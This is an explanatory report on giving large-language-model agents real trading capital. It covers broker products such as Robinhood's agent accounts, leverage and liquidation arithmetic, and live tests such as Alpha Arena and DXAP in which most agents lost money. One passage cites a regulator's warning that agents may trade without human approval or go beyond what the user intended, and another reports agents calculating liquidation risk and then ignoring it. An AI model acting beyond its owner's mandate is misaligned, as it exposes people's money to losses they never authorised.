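# Giving AI agents control of live trading capital, and releasing that capital in stages

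## What does it mean to give an AI agent trading capital?

An AI trading agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that repeatedly reads market data and issues buy and sell orders through software tools. Giving an agent live capital means letting it trade with real money, which it can lose. The usual way to test an agent beforehand is paper trading, in which it trades at live prices with a pretend balance. These agents now trade in retail brokerage accounts, on crypto exchanges and in a few hedge funds.

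The capital owner is the person or institution whose money is at risk. The owner gives the agent a mandate, which states what to pursue and within which limits. The harness is the software around the model, including the prompts, the data display, the order checks and the logs. In staged capital release, the owner gives the agent money in stages rather than all at once, and each new stage depends on how the agent did in the one before. A gate is the set of conditions for moving to the next stage. In a demotion, the owner returns the agent to an earlier stage or cuts its capital.

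### One trade, from mandate to balance

Suppose an owner puts $1,000 into an account at Robinhood, a large American retail broker, and tells an agent to buy a certain stock after its price falls sharply, spending at most $200 per order. Robinhood's help page *Trading with your agent* lists the tools an agent could use in the early version of the service, with enough detail to follow this trade.

The harness starts a run on a schedule or when the owner types a message. It assembles a prompt, a block of text containing the mandate, descriptions of the tools and any notes from earlier runs. The model gets market information only through this prompt. Some of the text it generates takes the form of tool calls, which are structured requests that the harness passes to the broker. One call returns the account's value and its buying power, the money available for new orders. Another returns live prices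 and the previous close for up to 20 shares. The harness adds the results to the prompt, and the model continues generating text.

Say the share closed yesterday at $54 and now costs $49.90. The model proposes an order for four shares at no more than $50 each. This is a limit order because it sets a maximum price; a market order would accept whatever price is on offer. Robinhood lists one tool that simulates an order and returns warnings, and a separate tool that places it. An owner who wants every trade simulated first therefore has to make sure the harness or the mandate requires it.

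The owner can state the $200 cap in the agent's mandate or set it as a limit at the broker. If the cap is only in the mandate, it is part of a prompt, and a model that misreads it can send an order for $800. If the limit is set at the broker, the broker's software rejects the larger order regardless of the model's output. Likewise, an instruction to "ask me first" works only if the model follows it, while a confirmation screen at the broker holds the order until the owner confirms it.

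Once the order has passed, the broker sends it to an exchange or to a trading firm that fills it. The fill may come at $49.95, five cents above the $49.90 in the prompt, because the price moved or because sellers ask slightly more than buyers offer. That difference is about 0.1 percent, or ten basis points, which is small for one trade but adds up to a large amount for an agent that trades fifty times a day. The account now holds $800.20 in cash and four shares, and its value moves with the share price.

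The next run starts from that changed account. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey drawing on 185 studies, describes the move from isolated prediction to this kind of closed loop, in which a system reads market signals, keeps a memory, reasons and issues orders. This matters for testing because a forecasting model starts fresh with each forecast, while an agent that spends its cash on Monday has none for a better opportunity on Tuesday.

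An owner who wants to stop the loop needs a kill switch, which immediately cancels open orders and blocks new ones. It does not sell what the agent has already bought, so those four shares stay in the account and keep gaining or losing value.

### Leverage, drawdown and liquidation

An owner who buys $200 of shares outright can lose at most $200, but with leverage, losses can exceed the money put in. Leverage is the size of a position divided by the money that backs it, so an agent that uses the $1,000 account to hold a $5,000 position trades at five times leverage. The other $4,000 is in effect a loan, and a 1% change in the position's price changes the account's value by 5%.

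To protect itself, the lender requires that the account's own money never fall below some share of the position's value, such as 5 percent. If losses bring it down to that level, the exchange or broker closes the position by force, which is called liquidation.

| Fall in price | Account without leverage | Account at five times leverage |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $950 | $750 |
| 10% | $900 | $500 |
| 15.8% | $842 | $210, at which point liquidation follows |

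A leveraged position is liquidated when the price falls by (1/L − m) / (1 − m), where L is the leverage and m is the required share. With m = 0.05, that is a fall of 15.8 percent at five times leverage and 5.3 percent at ten times, which many cryptocurrencies can lose in a day. If the price then recovers, the owner without leverage is back at $1,000, but the account with five times leverage stays near $210, less fees, because its position has been closed.

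Drawdown is the fall in an account's value from its highest point so far. An account that grows from $1,000 to $1,200 and then drops to $900 has lost 10 percent of the deposit, but its drawdown is 25 percent. Owners watch drawdown because earlier gains can otherwise hide a large loss. A related measure, the Sharpe ratio, compares returns with how much they vary. It is the average return above the risk-free rate (what the owner could earn on short-term government debt, for example), divided by the standard deviation of the returns. Neither number alone can show that an agent has an edge, which is an expected profit after costs that does not come from luck or a rising market.

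At first, Robinhood let agents place only long orders in shares, which are purchases that pay off if the price rises. But in its launch announcement, the company promised to add riskier instruments, including options, crypto, event contracts and futures. The leverage arithmetic applies directly to some of these.

### How an agent differs from an older trading algorithm

Computer programs have traded for decades. In the classic kind, a programmer writes the rule in advance, for example to buy when the average price of the last 50 days rises above the average of the last 200. The same prices always produce the same order. The owner can test the rule on twenty years of past prices (a backtest) and can read the code to see what it will do in situations that have not yet come up. Some later systems learned their rules from data, but most still took in a fixed set of numbers and produced a fixed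 kind of forecast.

A language-model agent has no such rule to read. The order it places depends on the model's parameters, the wording of the mandate and whatever text the harness has put in the prompt, so a small change of wording can change the order. Most models also generate text with some randomness, so two runs on identical data can end in different trades. In return, the owner gets an agent that can read an earnings report or a news story and act on instructions that would be hard to turn into code. One sample request in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* is for a portfolio of little-known companies across the AI supply chain, and no formula defines "little-known" or the limits of that supply chain.

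Because of that breadth, the owner cannot list in advance what the agent will do. The owner therefore has to rely on limits, approvals and the trading record for the assurance that reading the code used to provide.

In practice people mix the two. Another of Robinhood's sample requests is to buy $100 of a share every time it falls 2 percent or more in a day, which a few lines of ordinary code could handle. The company's launch announcement also gives a hypothetical example of an active trader who has an agent backtest a mean reversion strategy (a bet that prices far from their average will return to it) and then deploy it. In that example the model does a programmer's job. Depending on how the harness runs the strategy, the later trades may follow a fixed rule or a fresh judgment by the model each morning, and an owner should know which.

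### Four degrees of delegation

"The agent trades for me" can describe very different arrangements. The table sorts them by what the owner still decides. The sample instructions are adapted from examples from Robinhood and the press.

| Degree | What the agent does | What the owner still decides | Sample instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Analyses and suggests | Every order, which the owner places personally | Tell me which risks this portfolio carries |
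| Orders with approval | Prepares each order | Yes or no to each order | Buy $200 of Ford shares once I confirm |
| Free trading within limits | Picks the moment and sends orders | The strategy and the limits | Keep 20 percent in one share and 80 percent in another |
| Choice of strategy | Decides what to trade and why | The goal, the deposit and when to stop | Find the best opportunities in semiconductors and trade them |

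An AI agent's degree of control depends on the tools and permissions it is given, not on the model itself. When Robinhood opened to agents in May 2026, OpenAI had recently let ChatGPT users share their financial data and ask for analysis. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* noted that this feature could not carry out trades, so it was limited to advice. But Robinhood's help page explains how to connect ChatGPT to its trading tools, and a customer who does so lets the same chatbot go well beyond advice.

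The four degrees are also not strictly ordered. An owner can let an agent invent the strategy and still approve every order. Approval is then a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the owner can check an order's size and ticker but has little basis for judging whether it fits a strategy the agent designed. Approval also requires someone to be awake. Robinhood's own agents offer "Loops", standing tasks that can look for trades overnight, and an overnight Loop either trades without approval or waits until morning.

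Agents may also exceed the degree of control their owner chose. According to The Decoder, FINRA, which supervises American brokers, lists AI agents as a new risk area in its 2026 supervisory report. Among other risks, FINRA warns that an agent may act without human approval and may go beyond what the user intended.

### What the brokers offer

Robinhood (2026) announced on May 27 that customers could connect their own agents. The agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI systems use outside services. A customer links Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or another assistant to Robinhood, opens a dedicated account and deposits money in it. The customer gets a phone notification for each trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap.

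The separate account restricts the agent's trading more than its access to information. According to Robinhood's help page, a connected agent can trade only in its own account but can read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, positions, balances and order history.

Approval rules were fairly loose in this first version. The help page warned customers that an agent could trade without confirmation if they had told it to act without asking. Going by that wording, the safeguard depended largely on the customer's instructions to the agent. Robinhood's agentic credit card, launched the same day, had firmer controls. Only the customer could change its spending limit, and they could choose to approve every purchase.

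In late September the company released its own agents inside its app, for people who would never set up an MCP connection. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration for Fortune in which a user named the agent, chose its model from two by OpenAI and one by Anthropic, and gave it orders in plain English. The agent again has its own account. Users can now limit how much it trades at a time and require it to seek final approval before each transaction.

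Reports differ on whether trades need the user's approval by default. Roberts describes approval as something users can opt for. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *“美国散户大本营”Robinhood 推出 AI 智能体工具，可自动替用户盯盘交易* (2026) that the app asks users to confirm every trade by default but lets them turn this off. In both accounts the customer decides, so the same product lets an agent do anything from placing orders the customer has approved to choosing the strategy, and the customer can move between these by changing a setting.

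Roberts says that eToro and Public, two retail brokers, and Coinbase, the American crypto exchange, let customers connect outside agents over MCP, but that Robinhood is the only brokerage so far with a nontechnical agent at scale. Offering an MCP connection reveals little about how much a broker's customers delegate, because the connection can carry anything from advice to choice of strategy. How much they delegate depends on which tools the broker exposes, which limits it enforces on its own side, and what the customer has told the agent. A customer who brings an outside agent has to assemble part of the harness, while Robinhood supplies most of it for customers who use its September product, the in-app agent.

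### How many people have done it

The most widely circulated figure is more than 150,000 agent accounts at Robinhood, which both Roberts and IT之家 attribute to the company. Roberts writes that customers had opened these accounts with the technical version of the tool. The Information had earlier reported a company figure of more than 70,000 accounts as of early July, so the number roughly doubled over the summer, before the in-app agents arrived. Both figures count opened accounts, and a customer can open one without funding it or letting the agent trade.

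The amount of money in these accounts is a better measure. On the October 27 earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said customers held over $250 million in agentic accounts, according to the transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The figure deserves some caution because the transcript is a Chinese translation with some slips, including two different totals for Robinhood Gold subscribers. Tenev stressed that the accounts start empty and that customers have to choose to move money into them.

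Robinhood (2026) reported 28.9 million funded customers and $383 billion in assets at the end of October, so agent accounts belong to about half a percent of its customers and hold less than a tenth of one percent of its assets. Dividing the $250 million in agent accounts by 150,000 accounts gives roughly $1,700 per account, against about $13,000 for the average customer. The true average is probably lower, because the two figures are from different dates and more accounts will have opened in between. Model fees can be significant for an account that small. Robinhood offers one OpenAI model free until the end of the year and charges by usage for the others. An owner who spent $10 a month on a $1,700 account would have to earn 7 percent a year just to cover the fees.

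Another reported figure, nearly 30 million a day, almost certainly counts the times that agents use Robinhood's tools, not the trades they make. *Would You Let an AI Agent Trade Crypto for You?* (finanzen.at, 2026) describes it this way, while Roberts writes that agents are "transacting" on the platform that often. Robinhood (2025) reported that all its customers together made about 5 million trades a day in October 2025. If agents had since added 30 million, trading volume should have jumped, but average daily volume in shares was only 6 percent higher a year later. Thirty million daily trades in accounts worth $250 million would also leave only about $8 of capital for each trade. Thirty million tool calls across 150,000 accounts come to 200 per account per day, which is what one would expect from software that keeps checking prices.

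These small sums fit how customers use the accounts. Abhishek Fatehpuria, who runs brokerage products at Robinhood, told The Information that customers mostly use them to experiment. Some appear to use them mainly for research. Others compare an agent's results with their own or set several agents against each other. IT之家 reports that Robinhood has not compared the returns of customers who use agents with those of customers who do not.

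### Two decisions

An owner who opens one of these accounts decides both how freely the agent may trade, if at all, and how much it may lose. These two decisions are easy to confuse. If the owner approves orders out of habit, an agent that needs approval for every order but manages $50,000 can lose far more money than an agent that trades freely with $500.

Robinhood's design partly separates what the agent may do, which the connection and the approval setting govern, from what it may lose, which the deposit caps. The cap is exact for shares that the agent buys outright with the deposited money. It is less dependable elsewhere, and Robinhood warns in its disclosures that certain complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. An owner who lets an agent use such instruments has to set the maximum loss before the first trade, by some means other than the size of the deposit.

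## Have AI agents made money in live markets?

Most AI agents in public tests have lost money. A few finished ahead, some by 10 or 20 percent, but these tests lasted between two and ten weeks, too short to tell an edge from luck. Several tests also used paper trading, so an owner should check whether a test put real money at risk before drawing conclusions from its result.

### Why a backtest is not enough

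An owner would normally start with a backtest, because it costs little. Backtests work tolerably well for a fixed rule, but a language model has been trained on news stories, company reports and forum posts written after the events it is tested on. This problem is usually called look-ahead bias. A Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor gives the example of a model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020, after being trained on text that describes how that month went.

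A backtest can be badly misleading even if the model remembers only a few of the outcomes. Suppose a model makes one bet a day for 250 trading days, each bet wins or loses 1 percent, and the model guesses no better than a coin flip, so its expected profit is zero. If it remembers the outcome on just one day in ten, it wins those 25 bets, and the backtest shows an expected gain of about 25 percent, none of which would carry over to live trading.

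Instructing a model to ignore information from its training data does not remove that information from its parameters. Hiding names and dates helps only partly, since the prices alone may be enough to identify a famous crash. A better remedy is to test only on dates after the model's training data ends. For a new model, that leaves a few months of data at most, and the test period starts over with the next release.

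Agent backtests also suffer from more ordinary errors. For *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a paper account for several months and later reconstructed the same strategy in simulation. Over the overlapping dates, the reconstruction beat the account by 25.8 percentage points. Part of the gap came from a period when the account's orders did not fill, and from leftover holdings that the reconstruction did not have. Some simulated orders also filled at the opening price even though they relied on data from later that day.

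Live tests avoid look-ahead bias because the outcomes haven't happened yet. *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the shortage of systematic live testing as a critical gap, particularly in finance. But a live test may use a paper account, which trades simulated money at live prices. Such an account often fills orders of any size at the displayed price, and no other trader reacts to them.

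### Alpha Arena

The best-known contest with real money is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the design of the first season, which began in October 2025. Six models each received $10,000 to trade without human intervention on Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange where outsiders can check every trade. They traded perpetual futures on six large cryptocurrencies. These contracts follow a coin's price, never expire, and allow both leverage and bets on a fall. Every two to three minutes, Nof1's software sent each model prices, technical indicators and the state of its account, but no news.

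| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

The accounts together shrank from $60,000 to about $42,300, a loss of 30 percent in 17 days. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reproduces these balances from a post by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. The contest's website showed worse figures, and Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62 percent. The Asset reports that bitcoin returned roughly zero over the period, so a market crash does not seem to explain the losses.

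One trade that Nof1 documents suggests how much of this was chance. On October 19, with $10,259 in its account, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at 20 times leverage. The position was worth about $67,000, six and a half times the account. Within 16 hours bitcoin rose 2.8 percent to the model's profit target, and the position closed with a gain of about $1,840 before fees. If bitcoin had first fallen 1.5 percent, the model's stop-loss order, which closes a position at a preset price, would have locked in a loss of about $1,030. The account was worth about $12,300 just before the sale and less than half that two weeks later.

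The winner's record was just as unsteady. Ross (2025) notes in *Zero alpha* that around October 27 both Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money. Qwen therefore lost at least 39 percent of its balance in the final week and still won. While the two were ahead, Ross simulated a trader that bought and sold the same coins at random, with similar leverage and trading frequency. It matched the best model about 10 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of skill because the best model was one of six entrants, and the chance that at least one of six independent random traders would do that well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 percent.

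Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck and listed small samples and the short evaluation period among the season's flaws. The season does show that models behave differently when given the same prompt. For example, Claude almost never bet on prices falling, while Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often did.

A follow-up, season 1.5, ended in early December 2025. According to ThinkAdvisor, eight models traded U.S. technology stocks for two weeks in four separate contests, with $10,000 per model in each. The models received a range of signals in one contest, were asked to trade defensively in another, were told how their rivals were doing in a third, and traded with high leverage in the fourth. Six of the 32 results were profitable. The combined $320,000 starting portfolio lost about a third of its value.

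The exception was Grok 4.20, which entered as an unnamed "mystery model". Azhang announced that it had gained 12 percent on average and made money in all four contests, ForkLog reports. If so, Grok produced four of the six profits, and the other seven models produced two in 28 attempts. The contests covered the same kind of stocks over the same two weeks, so one lucky view of the market could have produced all four of Grok's profits. Judging whether Grok had an edge would also require knowing how those stocks performed over the two weeks, which the Bloomberg report doesn't include. The older Grok 4 had lost more than half its money a month earlier.

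Azhang concluded that "LLMs can't really make money by themselves" and need a sophisticated harness and data platform to have any chance. He has a commercial interest in that view, because Nof1's business is a system that lets retail traders build their own agents. In May 2026 the company was preparing a second season in which models could search the web, use more data and think for longer. No results from it appear to be public yet. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (November 27, 2026) covers two seasons, presumably the two above.

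### The Hong Kong currency test

In April 2026 the University of Hong Kong's business school had ten models trade major currency pairs, precious metals and an S&P index. Each had $100,000 and the same tools and leverage settings, and the researchers prescribed no strategy. The school's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reported that returns after six weeks ranged from a gain of 9.9 percent for Alibaba's Qwen to a loss of 15.1 percent for DeepSeek. Kimi and Seed, two other Chinese models, also made money. GPT and GLM finished near break-even, while Claude and MiniMax had larger losses.

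This was probably paper trading at live prices. The school calls it live trading and says that it connected the models to "live foreign exchange data" and gave each the same initial capital, but it does not say that the capital was real. A university would probably have mentioned risking a million dollars of real money.

The announcement also contradicts itself about which model won. It names Qwen as the most profitable model but says Kimi K2.5 had the strongest return over the same six weeks. The school describes the results as a snapshot of one set of market conditions.

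DeepSeek's results show how little such rankings carry over. It came second in Alpha Arena's first season but last in Hong Kong, where it ran a newer version in a different market. HKU Business School found that the ranking did not match its earlier tests of reasoning either, so a model's strength at reasoning or writing code was a poor guide to its trading results. More trading did not help. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made over 1,000 trades, and DeepSeek and Claude were among the clear losers.

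### DX Terminal Pro: 3,505 vaults with real ether

Contests with six or ten entrants provide little evidence about what happens when thousands of ordinary owners fund agents. The DX Research Group, a company that builds trading agents, has published the largest record of such funding. A company's measurements of its own products normally warrant suspicion, but these results are unflattering.

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems. The earlier, DX Terminal Pro, ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. Owners deposited ether, the Ethereum network's currency, in 3,505 vaults, which are blockchain accounts that an agent can trade from. Every vault used the same Qwen model, which owners steered with written instructions and with sliders for settings such as risk and trade size. The agents traded 12 memecoins, which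 are cryptocurrencies that have no business behind them and whose prices depend on popularity.

Only 16.2 percent of the vaults ended in profit. The median vault finished with 0.492 times its stake, a loss of about half. The most profitable group was the 87 owners who used only the sliders and never chatted with their agent, and 41 percent of them made a profit.

Owners nevertheless withdrew 4,589 of the 4,984 ether they had deposited, or 92 percent. This is compatible with a median loss of half because the median gives a small vault as much weight as a large one. For example, if nine owners each deposited 1 ether and withdrew 0.49, and a tenth deposited 50 and withdrew 50, the median loss would be 51 percent, but the group would have withdrawn 54.4 of its 59 ether, or 92 percent.

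Unequal deposits are only one possible explanation. Ether can also pass from losing vaults to winning ones, since an agent that sells a memecoin near its peak collects ether from later buyers. If ten vaults each started with 1 ether, and eight ended with 0.49 and two with 2.64, they would again hold 92 percent of the total deposited. Some owners may also have withdrawn ether that their agents had never traded. Barton and colleagues do not break the withdrawals down by vault size, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each of these contributed. The median is the more useful number for someone about to open a single vault.

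It was hard to make money in this market. Each swap cost 2.3 percent, so thirty swaps of a whole balance would halve it through fees alone, and the organizers periodically eliminated the weakest coin. The 3,505 vaults were also not independent trials, since nearly half of the active ones bought the same coin within one hour on March 1. The result is good evidence about one model in one harness over three weeks of memecoin trading, but much weaker evidence about an agent that buys shares through a broker.

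### DXAP, its successor, against retail traders

The group's second system, DXAP, began in June 2026 and lets users create agents that trade perpetual futures at Hyperliquid's live prices. Most accounts are paper accounts that start with $10,000. A small group of users also traded real money, with positions between $14 and $2,000, but Barton and colleagues analyze both kinds of account together and do not give a separate return for the real ones.

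They compared the agents with 1,961 human retail traders on the same exchange in mid-August.

| Measure | DXAP agents | Retail traders |
|---|---|---|
| Winning trades, over four days | 41% | 50% |
| Median return per trade, over four days | −0.094% | +0.002% |
| Median holding time, over four days | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |
| Accounts in profit, over one week | 15% | 53% |

The gap in winning trades is uncertain. If the 353 agent trades were independent, the margin of error on the 41 percent would be about 5 points either way. But trades opened on the same day rise and fall with the same market, and Barton and colleagues warn that margins calculated trade by trade in their data are about 2.5 times too narrow. Correcting for this gives a range of roughly 28 to 54 percent, which includes the retail figure. The comparison is somewhat firmer than this range suggests, because the retail traders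 traded on the same four days. However, the retail sample comes from a leaderboard, which may leave out people who lost everything and quit.

The share of trades that win also does not measure the size of the wins and losses. Software engineer Jake Nesler, interviewed in the Los Angeles Times article *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*, gave his agent about $30 of real money for prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The agent won around 60 percent of its bets on bitcoin's price but eventually lost all the money.

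The total loss is better evidence that DXAP's agents did badly. Between June 8 and July 26 they lost $217,000, adjusted to a uniform fee. If about 500 agents started with $10,000 each, the loss was roughly 4 percent of their combined starting balance. Without fees, they would still have lost $148,000. On July 12, no user was in profit.

Real trading would probably have gone worse. The paper-trading system filled every order at the current price and charged no funding, the regular payment between holders of long and short positions in perpetual futures. It also liquidated losing positions later than Hyperliquid would have.

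Positions that agents held for more than a day had a median return of +0.23 percent, against −0.15 percent for those they closed within an hour. But when Barton and colleagues sorted the agents by strategy, prompt template and starting date, no group had a profit they could distinguish from chance. An agent's rank in one period also barely predicted its rank in the next (the correlation was 0.018), so choosing the best agents from the first period would have worked about as well as choosing at random.

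### Does a better model trade better?

Qwen models won Alpha Arena's first season and, on most of the evidence, the Hong Kong test. But both DX systems also ran mainly on Qwen models, and both populations lost money, so these results are not enough reason for an owner to pick Qwen.

The DX Research Group tested the choice of model more directly in June 2026. It took 416 situations that its agents had faced in production over seven days and gave each one, with the same prompt, to three models: Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen 3.7. The researchers then compared each decision with the best available one in hindsight. The shortfall, which they call regret, is zero for a perfect decision.

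The three models' average regret ranged from 263.27 to 264.37 basis points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. In a variant where the models could not stay out of the market, their picks ranked almost exactly in the middle of the available options, as random picks would on average.

The models did differ in consistency. When the researchers repeated the same situation three times, Claude changed its choice of coin or direction in 35 percent of cases, and the Qwen models did so in 90 to 95 percent. Claude's steadier choices were no more profitable, and running it through the 416 situations cost $203.61, compared with $8.25 for the cheaper Qwen model.

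This result gives owners less reason to hope that paying for a stronger model will turn a losing agent of this kind into a winning one, but it doesn't prove that all frontier models trade equally well. Two of the three models are closely related. The test measures regret in hindsight, and most of that regret comes from price moves that no trader could have foreseen, which could hide a small real difference between models. The test also covers only single decisions over a short horizon, so it doesn't show which model would manage an account better for a year.

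In *When Agents Trade* (2025), Qian, Peng and colleagues found that changing the agent's design while keeping the same model affected results more than changing the model while keeping the same design. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, however, and no public live test appears to include a model released since September 2026.

### The favorable results

Jim Moran, who writes the blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 arenas in which AI models trade or bet on markets. Each had at least one model in profit, but the median model made money in only two, according to ThinkAdvisor. The median is the better guide to what an owner can expect, because a contest with ten entrants will usually have at least one profitable entrant even if they all trade at random.

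Agent Market Arena, a benchmark by Qian and colleagues, provides some of the best published numbers. For two months, its agents made one decision a day on two stocks and two cryptocurrencies, using simulated portfolios. Tesla shares rose sharply during that time, and simply holding them earned 46.9 percent, with a Sharpe ratio of 6.00 and a maximum drawdown of 6.3 percent. The best agent trading Tesla earned less, 40.8 percent, but had a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, which is extremely high by normal standards, and a smaller maximum drawdown of 4.4 percent.

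The same agent and model did better with BioMarin, a drug company, gaining 3.8 percent while the shares fell 6.9 percent. In bitcoin it lost 3.3 percent while the coin gained slightly. Mixed results like these are to be expected across dozens of combinations of agent, model and asset. The benchmark's formula for daily returns also does not subtract trading costs. AI Street's *benchmarking ai agents in live markets*, which includes an interview with two of the benchmark's creators, reports that most of the agents still struggled to beat buying and holding.

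Jia and colleagues ran a paper account that beat its benchmark by a much wider margin. It gained 34.5 percent from March 11 to August 28, 2026, while SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, gained 14.4 percent. The strategy bought about ten of the stocks that had recently risen most. Two analysts based on Claude Haiku 4.5 were supposed to adjust position sizes and the amount of cash, one by reading company news and the other by judging the economy.

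But no language model influenced the account during those months. The account ran on deterministic fallbacks, fixed calculations that replace the analysts' reports. The 34.5 percent is therefore the return of an ordinary trading algorithm in a good period for rising stocks. The account also had a drawdown of 26.8 percent, compared with 6.3 percent for SPY, and a lower Sharpe ratio than the fund.

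Jia and colleagues later tested the models in the reconstruction whose limits are described above. The versions with and without Claude all returned between 55.5 and 58.7 percent, and the differences were within the margin of error. The economic analyst recommended the same 5 percent cash reserve on nearly every date, and a rule that always kept 5 percent in cash, with no model, did about as well.

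Nesler, the engineer who lost his $30, had more success with a simulated $100,000. His agent gained about 7 percent in 30 days while the S&P 500 gained 4.5 percent, but the agent's drawdowns reached 22 percent. He had to push it repeatedly toward riskier trades because it kept returning to large, stable companies. He does not recommend giving it real cash.

Models look better in narrower tasks. Intelligent Alpha, a firm with a fund driven by language models, tests how well ten models predict whether companies' earnings will be above or below forecasts. In the last quarter of 2025 the best model, ChatGPT, was right 68 percent of the time. This may be useful to an investor, but the test does not measure profit. A correct prediction earns money only if the share price does not already reflect it.

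The best results may also be secret. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues this in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, on his blog magis. None of the bots he has tracked shows a lasting edge, and he finds their results indistinguishable from random. But he expects that anyone who builds a profitable one will trade with it quietly, because that pays better than publicity. Moran adds that the same agents should do better inside a hedge fund, with its private research and better execution. Both points are reasonable, and they limit what public contests can prove about professional firms. They are less reassuring for a retail owner, who has neither advantage. That owner mostly sees advertising. According to the Los Angeles Times, one post claiming a 5,860 percent return in two days on the prediction market Polymarket drew 4.7 million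 views before another account debunked it.

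## Why do trading agents lose money?

Fees account for about a third of the $217,000 that DXAP's agents lost, and the trades themselves lost the rest. The most detailed evidence on what went wrong comes from the DX Research Group, which built both of the systems it measured. Only the group has records linking each order to the prompt behind it. It also builds harnesses, which gives it a stake in one of its conclusions, that the harness matters more than the model. Outsiders cannot check most of the DXAP figures because the group publishes only aggregates.

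### Position size

Some coins move five or six times as much in an hour as others, and a careful trader takes smaller positions in the more volatile ones. To see whether DXAP's agents did this, Barton and colleagues sorted the 6,400 positions that agents had closed by July 24 into six equal bands, based on how much each coin's price had varied from hour to hour on the day before entry.

| Volatility band | Typical hourly move | Median leverage | Median position | Ended in liquidation | Median return, basis points |
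|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calmest) | 0.31% | 5× | $3,500 | 0.7% | −10.6 |
| 2 | 0.49% | 5× | $4,000 | 2.2% | −34.3 |
| 3 | 0.70% | 5× | $5,000 | 4.6% | −44.5 |
| 4 | 0.94% | 5× | $5,140 | 3.9% | −49.0 |
| 5 | 1.22% | 5× | $5,405 | 3.6% | −54.9 |
| 6 (wildest) | 1.75% | 5× | $5,000 | 4.3% | −98.2 |

Agents used the same leverage in every volatility band, and their positions were larger in the more volatile coins. A typical position gained or lost about $11 in an ordinary hour in the least volatile band and about $88 in the most volatile. To keep the hourly swing at $11, an agent would have had to cut its position in the most volatile coins to roughly $600. In the least volatile band, the median loss was about the same as the 11-basis-point fee for opening and closing a position.

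The agents' leverage depended mostly on their owners' settings. Each step up on a five-step risk slider added about 0.4 to leverage, and when an owner wrote a leverage figure into the strategy, the agent followed it closely. Nothing else Barton and colleagues measured, including market conditions and recent profits, had a comparable effect.

Only 205 of the 6,400 positions ended in liquidation, but they made up 74 percent of gross losses (losses before any gains are counted). Of the 205 liquidations, 128, or 62 percent, came from positions that combined a momentum strategy, which buys what has recently risen, with the maximum setting on the trading-frequency slider. About 11 percent of all positions used that combination, and roughly 18 percent of those were liquidated, compared with about 1.4 percent of the rest. None of 411 momentum positions with a lower frequency setting were liquidated.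 The frequency setting itself may not be the cause, because owners who choose the maximum may also want higher leverage.

The group also tried to fix the problem through the prompt, by requiring the model to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation and state that distance before entering a position. Agents did so in 45 percent of entries, and this did not change the size of their positions. Positions were liquidated more often when agents stated the distance than when they did not, 5.8 percent of the time against 1.2 percent. Barton and colleagues think agents stated it mainly when they were already planning an aggressive trade.

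If the model can calculate the danger correctly and then ignore it, something outside the model has to enforce the limit. Xia and colleagues recommend hard limits on order size and leverage, which separate software checks before any order goes out. Barton and colleagues want the trading tool to lower leverage as volatility rises.

### Choosing from the displayed list

DXAP's harness showed each agent a short list of "movers": the three coins that had gained most, the three that had lost most and the three with the highest trading volume. Agents opened 46.5 percent of their positions in coins on this list. If they had picked at random from the available coins, the figure would have been 8.9 percent.

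A coin that has just jumped might attract traders even if it weren't on the list. To test whether the list itself affected the choices, Barton and colleagues compared the third-biggest gainer, which the agents saw on the list, with the fourth-biggest, which they didn't. The two are otherwise much alike, but agents picked the third-biggest 1.75 times as often, with an uncertainty range of 1.49 to 2.06. This is the best causal evidence from the live systems, because the cutoff at three was a display choice unrelated to the coins.

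The effect on the agents' choices was large, but it seems to have cost them little. Barton and colleagues estimate the cost at between nothing and $17,000, depending on the assumptions. However, the list encouraged agents to chase prices. The price had typically moved about 1.4 percent in the direction of the trade in the four hours before entry, then moved slightly against it in the four hours after, though the later move was too small to distinguish from zero.

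*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models in 91 backtests on large American stocks, showing them each headline only after its publication time. The five models that traded regularly all favored stocks with positive news, but the news score in the prompt had almost no relation to a stock's performance over the following week (a correlation of 0.004). When Wang removed the headlines in tests with two of the models, their returns fell by an average of 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error. Agents can evidently trade on information in the prompt whether or not it predicts anything, so an owner who adds a news feed may change what the agent buys without improving its results.

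### Exits

In 43.2 percent of DXAP's positions, the price moved at least 3 percent in the agent's favor within 24 hours. About half of those positions closed at a loss, and only 13.3 percent kept at least half of the gain. Barton and colleagues treat this as profit that the agents reached and then failed to keep.

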